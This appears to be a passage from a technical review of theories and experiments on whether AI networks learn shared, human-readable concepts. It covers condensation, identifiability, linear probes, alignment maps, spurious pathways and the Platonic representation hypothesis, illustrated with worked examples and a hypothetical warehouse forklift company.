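In relativity, a single geometric object determines both distances and times, but in the limit where Newton's theory applies, it splits into two, one for space and one for time. If physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, a mind that worked mainly at another scale might settle on other concepts. This is a good reason to doubt that all possible minds converge on the same concepts. It gives less reason to doubt convergence in AI systems that learn from human records of a human-sized world, although the shared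 records may then explain any convergence.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, starts from the different problem of how to organise information so that any question can be answered by looking up as little as possible. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares this to running an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the possible questions. A visitor asks all her questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only thing to minimise is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

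It is therefore more efficient to keep material that several answers share in a separate notebook. For example, questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both involve differential equations. If both subjects' notebooks explain these, the clerk must fetch the explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both. A third notebook, tagged with both subjects, avoids the duplication.

In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, called the givens. For each set of tags T there is a latent Y(T), which can be empty. The latents tagged with a given must together determine it. For a set of questions Q, the score is

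score(Q) = Σ H(Y(T) | every Y(U) whose tags U include all of T and more),

where the sum runs over every T that has at least one tag in Q. The conditioning reflects the fact that a clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches all those with the same tags and more, so she can use them to make sense of it. The score can never be lower than the joint entropy of the answers to Q. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible Q.

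For example, suppose three towns report on five weather events, and an independent fair coin flip determines whether each event occurs. S is a storm over the whole region, F is sea fog that affects only the two coastal towns, and A, B and C are local events. Town 1 reports (S, F, A), town 2 reports (S, F, B), and town 3 reports (S, C). The table compares three ways of filing this information. In the last, S is tagged with all three towns, F with towns 1 and 2, and each local event with only its own town.

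| Question | Fewest bits possible | One notebook per town | One notebook for everything | Filed by tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Town 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Towns 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Towns 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three towns | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Only the last arrangement is perfect. If a clerk wrongly tagged the fog with all three towns, answering a question about town 3 alone would take 3 bits instead of 2.

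Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same givens must correspond. For any set of tags, the latent with exactly those tags and all the latents with those tags and more form a bundle. Each bundle in one condensation determines the matching bundle in the other, and vice versa. In the weather example, every perfect condensation has a latent equivalent to S, because no other latent has more tags than S. It also has a bundle equivalent to the pair (S, F), but it need not have a latent equivalent to F. A second desk could replace F with a bit that is 1 when S and F differ, and its scores would be just as good, even though that bit alone gives no information about the fog.

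No natural latent exists over all three reports. S is the only information that all three share, but it doesn't mediate between them, because the fog still correlates the two coastal towns' reports given S. Condensation can represent both S and the fog. When an exact natural latent does exist, we can build a perfect condensation by giving the latent all the tags and giving each observable its own notebook. The uniqueness of natural latents is therefore a special case of the theorem on perfect condensations.

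Condensation makes some progress on whether concepts are discrete, because it sorts shared information by what it is relevant to. It doesn't help with the gear, however, because every patch of the gear reveals both its speed and its temperature. The two therefore have the same tags and belong in the same notebook, and the theorem doesn't determine whether to write them there separately or as two mixtures.

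Some givens have no perfect condensation. For example, suppose two answers are independent fair coin flips, and a third is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the answers are independent, but together they determine the third. Keeping each answer in a separate notebook takes 3 bits for all three questions, when 2 would be enough. Any shared notebook that saves the extra bit means that some smaller set of questions takes more bits. Demski notes that in some cases even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

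A perfect condensation also requires something like redundancy, since any one of the givens that a latent is tagged with must determine the latent by itself. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes this requirement. In an "almost perfect" condensation, any sufficiently large group of those givens must nearly determine the latent. The paper's example is a bag of biased dice, where each given is the sum of one roll of each of two dice. We can infer little about either die from a single sum. But if each die contributes to many sums, with a variety of partners, we can infer every die's bias from the sums together. The variety matters because if two dice always appeared together, we could not tell which bias belonged to which die.

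Eisenstat describes the consequences informally. The latents in two almost perfect condensations should match one to one if they have sufficiently different tags. If the tags are too similar, a small set of latents in one condensation still determines each latent in the other. He calls the dice example artificial and wants to find more realistic ones.

Many realistic cases have no clear separation. If the givens are the colours of points in a picture, the latent for the shape of a tree and the latent for one of its branches may have similar tags. In a magnet near its critical temperature, large regions of aligned atoms contain smaller islands of the opposite alignment, with similar shapes at every scale. One agent might summarise a day-long random walk by the walker's position at noon and then at nine and three, and another by the positions at ten, one and four. A few of the first agent's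 variables roughly determine each of the second agent's, but the variables don't match one to one. Such a few-to-one correspondence could still be useful for translation, though it would not give the discrete set of shared concepts that Wentworth predicts.

Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, so a notebook counts as short even if it would take centuries to decode. He also finds the rules for fetching notebooks artificial, though the results depend on them. And the theory provides a way to score an arrangement but not to find a good one.

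Condensation depends on the choice of variables as much as natural latents do. If the givens are the positions of the two particles on the track, the pair's rough location belongs in a shared notebook, but if they are the centre and the gap, there is nothing to share. Demski suggests thinking of the givens as questions that interest the agent rather than as raw observations. That makes the assumption easier to understand, but the theorem then applies only to agents who already have the same questions. He also reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and is looking for what agents have in common, without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But where a perfect condensation exists, the theorem does fix the correct latents, up to the ambiguities above.

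### Identifiability in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers study whether the data determine a unique set of variables. They assume that hidden variables z₁, …, zₙ produce each observation x through an unknown function, x = f(z). The hidden variables are identifiable if any two models that fit the data perfectly have the same variables, apart from their order and how their values are encoded. Formally, each variable ẑᵢ in one model equals hᵢ(zⱼ), where hᵢ is an invertible function and each ẑᵢ is matched with a different variable zⱼ in the other model. For example, one network might store a gear's speed as its fourth variable, in revolutions per minute, while another stores it as its ninth, in revolutions per second.

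Without further assumptions, even unlimited data isn't enough to recover the underlying variables. Suppose the speed and temperature of a gear are independent and, in suitable units, both follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and follow that curve. A model that stores these two mixtures can fit the data exactly as well as one that stores speed and temperature, as can models that store any of infinitely many other mixtures. The same problem arises for any two independent continuous variables, because we can stretch them into bell curves, mix them, and stretch the results back.

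Zheng, Xie and Zhang avoid this problem in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) by using observations with class labels. They point out that children learn concepts by comparing different kinds of things. In their example, a shark is a predator, has a sleek body and lives in the ocean, while a turtle has a shell and lives in the ocean. Their first theorem is that, for any pair of classes, a model can separate the concepts that belong to only one class from all the concepts of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles separates "shell" from "ocean", but doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", since the shark has both and the turtle has neither.

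To separate every concept, they need a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, some class must have it, and a group of classes that lack it must between them have all the other concepts. Suppose the concepts are wings, fur and swimming, each a quantity that can vary. Bats have wings and fur, otters have fur and swim, and penguins have wings and swim. The condition holds for wings because bats have them, while otters lack them but have fur and swim. In the same way, bats and penguins satisfy the condition for fur, and otters and bats satisfy it for swimming.

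Under this condition, the second theorem shows that every concept that varies with the class is identifiable up to order and relabelling. Background factors that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, can be separated from the other concepts but may remain mixed with each other, unless further conditions hold on how they affect the observations.

Zheng and colleagues give dog breeds as a case where the condition fails. If barking and fur are typical of every breed, comparing breeds can't separate the two concepts. The first theorem still applies to any concepts that differ between classes.

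The theorems don't restrict the type of concept or the form of f to a particular family, but they do require f to be smooth and each observation to determine all the hidden variables. The second condition fails if a worker can be hidden behind a crate, because the picture is the same whether she is there or not. The concepts must also be independent once we know the classes, and the fitted model must not use more links between classes and concepts than there really are. Most developers don't train networks with that last constraint.

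In tests on artificial data that met the conditions, the recovered concepts correlated more closely with the true ones than when the conditions on structure were dropped. On photographs of clothes, the method found factors that looked like sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. In pictures of faces, some concepts remained mixed together. The evidence from real pictures is weaker because the researchers had no list of true concepts for them and judged the factors by eye.

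*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which learn by predicting the next word. It assumes that hidden concepts generate both the text so far and the next word. Under this assumption and a diversity condition, the model's internal representation is approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. This setup is closer to how developers train models. But a linear transformation can mix all the concepts together, so someone who wanted to read one of them would still have to find the right combination.

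### What each theory assumes and guarantees

| Theory | What the two models must agree on | Other main assumptions | What corresponds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural latents | Predictions about the observables | Both latents mediate, and one is also redundant | The redundant latent is a function of the other agent's latent |
| Perfect condensation | The givens and their probabilities | Both have the lowest possible score for every set of questions | Each latent, taken together with those that have the same tags and more |
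| Almost perfect condensation | The givens and their probabilities | Large enough groups of givens nearly determine each latent | Single latents if their tags are well separated, and otherwise small sets of latents |
| Zheng and colleagues | Class labels, and the probabilities of observations in each class | Observations determine the concepts, which are independent given the classes, and the classes are diverse | Each concept that varies with the class, with the background factors as a block |
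| *I Predict Therefore I Am* | Predictions of the next word | Hidden concepts generate the text, and the data are diverse | Approximate log-probabilities of the concepts, up to a linear transformation |

The theories differ in how closely they tie a concept to the process that generated the data. A natural latent doesn't have to be a cause of anything. An identifiability theorem shows when the variables that generated the data can be recovered, which helps translate between AI and human concepts only if the human concept is one of those variables.

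Identifiability results give the forklift company practical advice about what data to collect. If people and reflective jackets only ever appear together in the labelled clips, "person" and "jacket" have the same pattern across the classes. Structural diversity then fails, and the network may store a mixture of the two. To separate them, the company would need clips of people without jackets and of jackets hanging on hooks.

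## From shared information to a readable representation in a trained network

Jenner and colleagues show how a translation can exist and still be useless. Their example is a one-way permutation, which shuffles a set of values in a way that is easy to apply but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to undo.

One number can contain all the information in another even when recovering the original is impractical. For example, raising 2 to the power of each whole number from 1 to 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 11 gives 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Each result appears once, so a short table is enough to recover the original number. If a well-chosen prime about 600 digits long replaces 11, and a suitable base replaces 2, each result still corresponds to exactly one original number. A laptop can compute the result in a fraction of a second, but no known method could recover the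 original within a lifetime on existing computers.

Suppose Alice's natural latent L is a number of this size, and Bob's network stores only the shuffled version, K. Both latents satisfy mediation and redundancy with zero error. Each determines the other, so under the translation theorem they count as one latent with two sets of labels. Alice can quickly compute K from L, but she can't recover L from K.

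Jenner and colleagues point out that when people say two minds share a concept, they mean that translating it between them is fairly easy, and that ordinary information theory can't express this ease. They contrast this with interpretability researcher Chris Olah's version of universality, which also covers the circuits that networks use to process information.

### What a bound on the translation would need

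The procedure in the proof of the translation theorem takes little computation if Bob's network can generate a sample of X₂ from K, because it then needs only one run of the network plus the work of recognising the concept. A network that efficiently generates pictures from a scrambled latent must therefore contain what is needed to unscramble it.

In the vault example, this recipe would only reproduce the human simulator's answer. It also doesn't apply to networks that generate no observables. A network that only decides when to brake, for example, needs to extract no more from K than braking requires.

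A theorem for other networks would have to limit the translation's running time and its length in bits. The length matters because it determines how many examples are enough to trust a translation. Suppose the company considers only translations of at most 1,000 bits and finds one that makes no mistakes on 70,000 labelled clips. By a standard result in learning theory, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate on further clips from the same source is below 1%. If it considers translations of up to a million bits, it needs about 70 million clips for the same guarantee.

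The theorems on natural latents and condensation contain no such limits. *I Predict Therefore I Am* comes closer to providing them, because a linear transformation takes little compute and is fairly easy to fit, but the concepts it recovers need not be human concepts.

Jenner and colleagues mention a version of information theory that counts information only if a predictor with limited computation can use it. Under this version, K would provide almost no information about L. They thought that the existing results might mostly carry over, but that important changes could be necessary. In ordinary information theory, processing a message never increases the information it provides about its source. One difficulty is that this rule would no longer hold, because unscrambling K increases the information a limited predictor can use. Any proof that relies on the rule would need a new argument.

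### How far selection theorems go

For networks it hasn't measured, the company needs a selection theorem. Such a theorem might state that every network trained in a certain way to a certain accuracy has a layer that mediates between the camera and the badges to within 0.01 bits. When Jenner and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, no selection theorem implied any form of universality.

The nearest results concern world models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that has to make good decisions after many different changes to its environment, such as someone fixing one variable at a chosen value. It assumes that the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the other variables that influence the payoff. For almost all such environments, it proves that an optimal agent's decisions across all the changes determine the causal relationships,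 and their probabilities, among all the variables that influence the payoff. A nearly optimal agent's decisions determine an approximate model. The proof mixes two changes in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent switches decisions.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) uses goals in place of changes to the environment. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that can pursue long sequences of goals almost as well as possible. Suppose a forklift on a wet ramp reaches the top on 30% of attempts. We give the agent a choice between two goals:

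- Take action a first, then reach the top at most k times in 100 attempts.
- Take action b first, then reach the top more than k times in 100 attempts.

The first action reveals which outcome the agent considers more likely. A perfect agent chooses the second goal while k is below 30 and the first once k reaches 30, so we learn the probability to within about 0.01. If we do this for every state, action and result, we can reconstruct the table of transition probabilities. The estimates improve with longer goals and more reliable agents.

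*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also shows that the goals in the original proof only require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely when it moves at random, not to move around intelligently. This makes the theorem less surprising, because an agent that can always pick the more likely of two outcomes already knows a good deal about their probabilities. The extension has limits. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so we can't recover them from its behaviour.

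These theorems could help the company test premise 1, that people and the model make the same predictions. They don't show that the model has human concepts, because the researcher supplies the list of states and the model extracted by the method describes only how those states follow one another. If the states are camera pictures, we get a model of which picture comes next, and we still have to decide which pictures contain a person. The method also uses only behaviour, so it would produce the same result for a network that encrypts everything between its inputs and outputs.

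*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) analyzes when training makes a concept readable from a network's activations in the same way in different contexts. For example, the concept could be "person" and the context day or night. The daytime direction for "person" is the average activations for an aisle with someone in it minus the average activations for an empty aisle, both by day. The nighttime direction is calculated the same way at night. α is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. If α is 1, the same direction represents a person both by day and at night.

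They solve this exactly for a two-layer linear network with two yes-or-no concepts. The result depends on a ratio ν, which compares how strongly the data vary with an interaction between the concepts and how strongly they vary with the concept itself. Here the interaction is whether the clip shows either a person by day or an empty aisle by night. If νₓ is the ratio for the inputs and ν_y the ratio for the outputs that the network learns to produce, then after long training

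α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

If the network learns to output "person" and "day" separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. With νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, α is only 0.67.

This affects how well a daytime probe works at night. By their approximation, a probe that misclassifies 0.13% of night clips when α is 1 misclassifies 2.3% when α is 0.67 and half when α is 0. The formula assumes that someone has already adjusted the probe's threshold to the midpoint between the two night-time averages, so the company would need some night clips even in the best case.

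The exact solution also assumes a very symmetrical dataset and a final layer that is always optimal for the current activations. In a deep image network, however, Yang and colleagues found that α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. They also proved that two common nonlinear functions weaken the agreement between directions. In DINOv3 and Gemma 4, removing nonlinearities made linear probes work better in new contexts. These results describe how training shapes the representation of two concepts that are built into the set-up. They don't explain why a network would learn "person" if its training data didn't depend on people.

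### Reading a concept and changing it

Without a selection theorem that covers its network, the company has to examine the network directly. One way is to fit a linear or nonlinear probe to the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept that a probe of that kind can extract.

A probe that is too simple may miss a concept the network represents, while one that is too powerful may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, a large enough probe could learn to detect people from a layer that only copies the camera picture. Researchers have suggested checking how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but they never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

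A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Researchers test whether it does by changing the network's activations. One common method, called steering, adds a fixed vector to them.

A probe and a steering vector should not be treated as the same direction, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why. Suppose two activations each rise by 1 when a person appears, and a probe adds them together. The steering vector and the probe's weights are then both (1, 1). If the first activation is recorded in units a tenth as large, the steering vector becomes (10, 1), but the probe's weights must become (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. The two lists are now almost at right angles, although the network hasn't changed.

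For the same reason, we can't always treat the angle between two directions as a fact about the model. Yao and colleagues show that in a standard attention layer, which lets a language model use information from earlier words, we can transform the internal "queries" and "keys" in ways that change the angles between them without changing any output. The company would therefore have to test separately whether its detector for "person" also works well for controlling the model's behavior concerning people.

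### Alignment maps

Researchers can also test a whole proposed explanation of how the network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a small circuit with four inputs. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match. They also describe a small neural network that implements the circuit. One unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units are equal exactly when the first two inputs match, so we can read B₁ from them.

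An alignment map is a function of this kind that matches a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. To test it, we run the network on the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, for which B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. We then replace the activations of the B₁ units with those from a run on 1, 0, 1, 0, for which B₁ is 0. According to the circuit, the output should change to 1. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted output is the map's interchange accuracy.

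Much depends on which maps they allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a second system that stores whether the first two inputs match, D₁, and the final answer, D₂. Its output copies D₂, so changing D₁ alone has no effect. But if we treat D₁ as B₁ and define a new variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ match, that variable equals B₂, and the system looks exactly like the original circuit. Changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed then means changing D₂ as well, so our map contains a step from B₁ to the answer that the system never performs.

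Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is very general. If alignment maps can be any reversible functions, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital pictures can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
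- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and then output new activations that produce the required answer. It acts like an enormous lookup table, so its success is no evidence that the network computes those variables.

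Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the matching task in which each input is a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the interchange accuracy for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible nonlinear maps, but it also exceeded 80% when such maps were used on an untrained network with random weights.

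They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps were close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

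A defender of alignment maps can reply that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. The experiments partly support this. The learned maps worked on test sentences with familiar names, but interchange accuracy was low when the test used names that hadn't appeared in training. The forklift company could run a similar test by fitting the map in some warehouses and testing it in others. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to accept.

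Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the concept linearly. They were inclined to believe that it does in the name task, because the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's performance, but they couldn't turn this intuition into a formal argument. A linear map may miss a concept that the network stores in some other way.

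### Spurious pathways in linear maps

Even a linear map can pass the interchange test without finding anything the network uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. No other part of the model reads this unit. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

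To see what goes wrong, we can imagine a model whose activations are two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the model writes "is" if the second is negative and "are" if it is positive. The activations for "the man" might be (−1, −0.5) and those for "the woman" (1, −0.5), so both take "is". If we replace only the component of "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "the woman", we add (1, 1) to the activations for "the man". This gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "the man are". The verb changes because the diagonal combines two unrelated parts of the model, but it looks as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

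The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a rotation, the usual choice in these experiments. In Pythia-1B, maps only slightly more flexible than rotations found the false link between gender and verb number.

The second experiment is more worrying because it tests an explanation that researchers had taken seriously. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, replacing its "carry" variable with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible maps appeared to find it. However, Sutter and colleagues found that, of the two dimensions involved, one direction separated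 sums with and without a carry, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. Deleting both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use them for addition.

By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which is a genuine feature, the representations of singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and those of plural subjects were in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separated the inputs could also line up with the direction that changed the output.

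The same mistake could be dangerous in a warehouse. Suppose a model driving a truck brakes whenever it detects a reflective jacket, and one of its layers also separates clips with people from clips without them. An alignment map could link that distinction to the direction that controls the brakes. Swapping in "person" would then make the truck brake in every test, and the company might conclude that the truck brakes for people, even though it would not brake for a visitor without a jacket.

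### A test for one concept

The company could combine these methods to test whether a network has a readable version of "a person is in the aisle". Suppose the network predicts the badge signal from the camera picture and passes everything through one narrow layer. The error figures below are hypothetical.

1. The company chooses the camera picture and the badge signal as its observables. It stages clips with someone in the aisle half the time, and staff who can see the whole aisle label them. It also varies the lighting and clothing independently of whether anyone is there.

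2. It estimates the errors in the conditions. If the best detector that uses only the picture is wrong 1% of the time, and the best one that uses only the badge signal is wrong 2% of the time, the redundancy errors are at most 0.08 and 0.14 bits. For mediation, the company compares two predictors of the badge signal, one that sees only the layer and one that also sees the picture. If the picture reduces the average uncertainty from 0.21 to 0.20 bits, the mediation error is about 0.01 bits. The total is 0.23 bits, so the best possible translation is wrong on at most about 12% of clips. The layer must also be too narrow to store the picture.

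3. It fits a translation of a kind chosen in advance, such as a linear probe. It fits the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network. If that works equally well, the company may still have a usable detector, but it has no evidence that training gave the network the concept.

4. It swaps the value of the concept between clips and checks whether the network's badge prediction changes as expected. It also checks that ordinary clips with people already lie in the region where the network predicts a badge, and that deleting the direction makes these predictions worse. A direction that passes only the swap test may be a spurious pathway.

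5. It repeats the tests in conditions that were missing from the earlier steps, such as another warehouse or an aisle full of smoke. If the probe finds the person in all of 3,000 independent clips, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one person in a thousand under those conditions.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for a natural latent in a trained network. Wentworth and Lorell give the conditions for the second step, but their 2025 paper contains theorems and no measurements of networks. The experiments on alignment maps cover much of the last three steps for variables such as the order of two names, but they don't estimate mediation or redundancy.

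A partial failure might be the most informative outcome. If the errors in the second step were small but no simple translation worked in the third, researchers would have a real network that contains a human concept in a form they can't read. They would then know that the problem illustrated by the one-way permutation occurs in practice as well as in theory.

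## Evidence that different models learn similar representations

If the world's structure favours certain concepts, networks with different designs and training data should organise the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers can test this without knowing which concepts the networks use. They run two networks on the same inputs, find which inputs produce similar activations in each network, and compare the results. A representational similarity score expresses this comparison as one number, usually between 0 and 1. Comparing the activations number by number wouldn't help, because even two networks with the same design represent the same input with different activations if they start training from different random values.

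### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate started with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when their designs, tasks and kinds of data differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. In the hypothesis, the shadows are pictures and texts, and the reality is the probability distribution of the events that produce them.

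One of their experiments used 78 vision models and 1,000 photographs of places. For each photograph, they found the ten others with the most similar activations in one model, did the same for a second model, and counted how many photographs appeared in both sets of ten. They also tested every model on 19 image-classification tasks. Models that did well on many tasks agreed with each other more than weak models did. However, 61 of the 78 were ResNets, an older design, and most of these were trained by similar methods on different image collections, some synthetic. The weak models may have disagreed partly because their training images were so different.

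The better-known experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models received only the pictures and the language models only the captions. If a vision model places a picture of a lighthouse near one of a harbour, a language model with similar representations should place their captions close together too. Huh and colleagues scored each pair of models by the average share of ten nearest neighbours they had in common. The scores rose steadily as the language models got better at predicting text. The highest was 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 (10/1,023) for random neighbours. The agreement is therefore well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

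The score also depended on how they measured it. They averaged each language model's activations over the whole caption because the activations at the last word alone gave no strong signal. They also kept only the best match among all pairs of layers.

Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised world in which every picture corresponds to exactly one event, and so does every caption. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The best it can do is to arrange its activations so that the dot product for observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

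log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. For two umbrellas on the same day in the earlier example, it is log₂(0.41/0.25), or 0.71 bits. Pictures and captions each correspond one to one with events, so the probabilities are the same for all three, and a network trained on pictures ends up with the same dot products as one trained on captions.

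In that world, the event is an exact natural latent over the picture and the caption, because either one determines the event and the event fully explains the connection between them. But the argument concerns the arrangement of all the inputs together, and doesn't establish whether a network has a separate variable for any one concept. Real captions also leave out most of what a picture shows, and text can state things that no picture shows, such as that somebody believes in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues suggested that missing information limits how far two models can agree. In support, they found that more detailed captions gave higher scores.

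### Neighbour overlap and global similarity

The score in these experiments is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, it is the fraction of the k closest inputs in model A that are also among the k closest in model B, and these fractions are averaged over all inputs. The score depends only on which inputs are closest to each other in each model.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs, including those that are far apart. It first subtracts each model's average activations, then takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are these dot products in the two models, then

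CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

When each model stores only one number per input, this is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two lists of numbers. Here are three such models, with made-up activations for eight words:

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| cat | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| lion | 4 | 101 | 4 |
| car | 100 | 3 | 100 |
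| van | 101 | 4 | 103 |
| boat | 103 | 103 | 101 |
| ship | 104 | 104 | 104 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, with dog paired with wolf, cat with lion, car with van, and boat with ship, so the models' neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 1. But model B puts dog and car at one end of the scale and cat and boat at the other, so its CKA with model A is only 0.004. Models A and C both separate animals from vehicles, and their CKA is 0.999, but no word has the same nearest neighbour in both, so their neighbour overlap is 0.

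Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap, which checks only which inputs are close, because it may not matter whether two models agree on precisely how different an orange is from Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but a shared statistical model of reality would make all the distances match, so the evidence for the hypothesis was weaker than the claim.

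### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. CKA is positive for unrelated activations, and it grows as the number of activations per layer rises relative to the number of inputs. Larger networks also have more layers. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the best score among the pairs will be higher by chance alone.

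To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recalculated the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance depends on k and the number of inputs but not on the width of the network. The pattern was similar for videos and their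 captions when the video model was large enough.

They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

### Calibrating the maximum

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself can remove a genuine trend. With randomly paired inputs, the expected CKA of two layers is

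√(d_A × d_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs and d is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of effective dimension 20 have a chance level of 0.02, and two of dimension 200 have a chance level of 0.20. The threshold for the best pair of layers comes mostly from the layers with the highest effective dimension. These need not be the layers that produced the best raw score.

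Suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has a raw score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. Calibration changes the scores to 0.22 and 0.19, so the larger model looks less similar to the vision model. If the 0.20 threshold comes from a layer that was not part of the match, this reversal is weak evidence about the layers that did match.

They measured how consistently CKA rises with size in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

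| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the best layer pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia's trend remained because its raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of size, while the threshold grew by only 0.0063. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, from either the middle or the end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family.

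This weakens the case against global convergence, but it isn't strong evidence in favour. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a meaningful significance test. Shi and colleagues also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. The results also depended on preprocessing. Shi and colleagues first used the original study's method, which rescales activations to a standard length and caps unusually large ones. With this method, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ. When they rescaled the activations without capping them, both measures fell with size. Shi and colleagues therefore seem right to call global convergence an open question, and the direction of the neighbour trend isn't entirely certain either.

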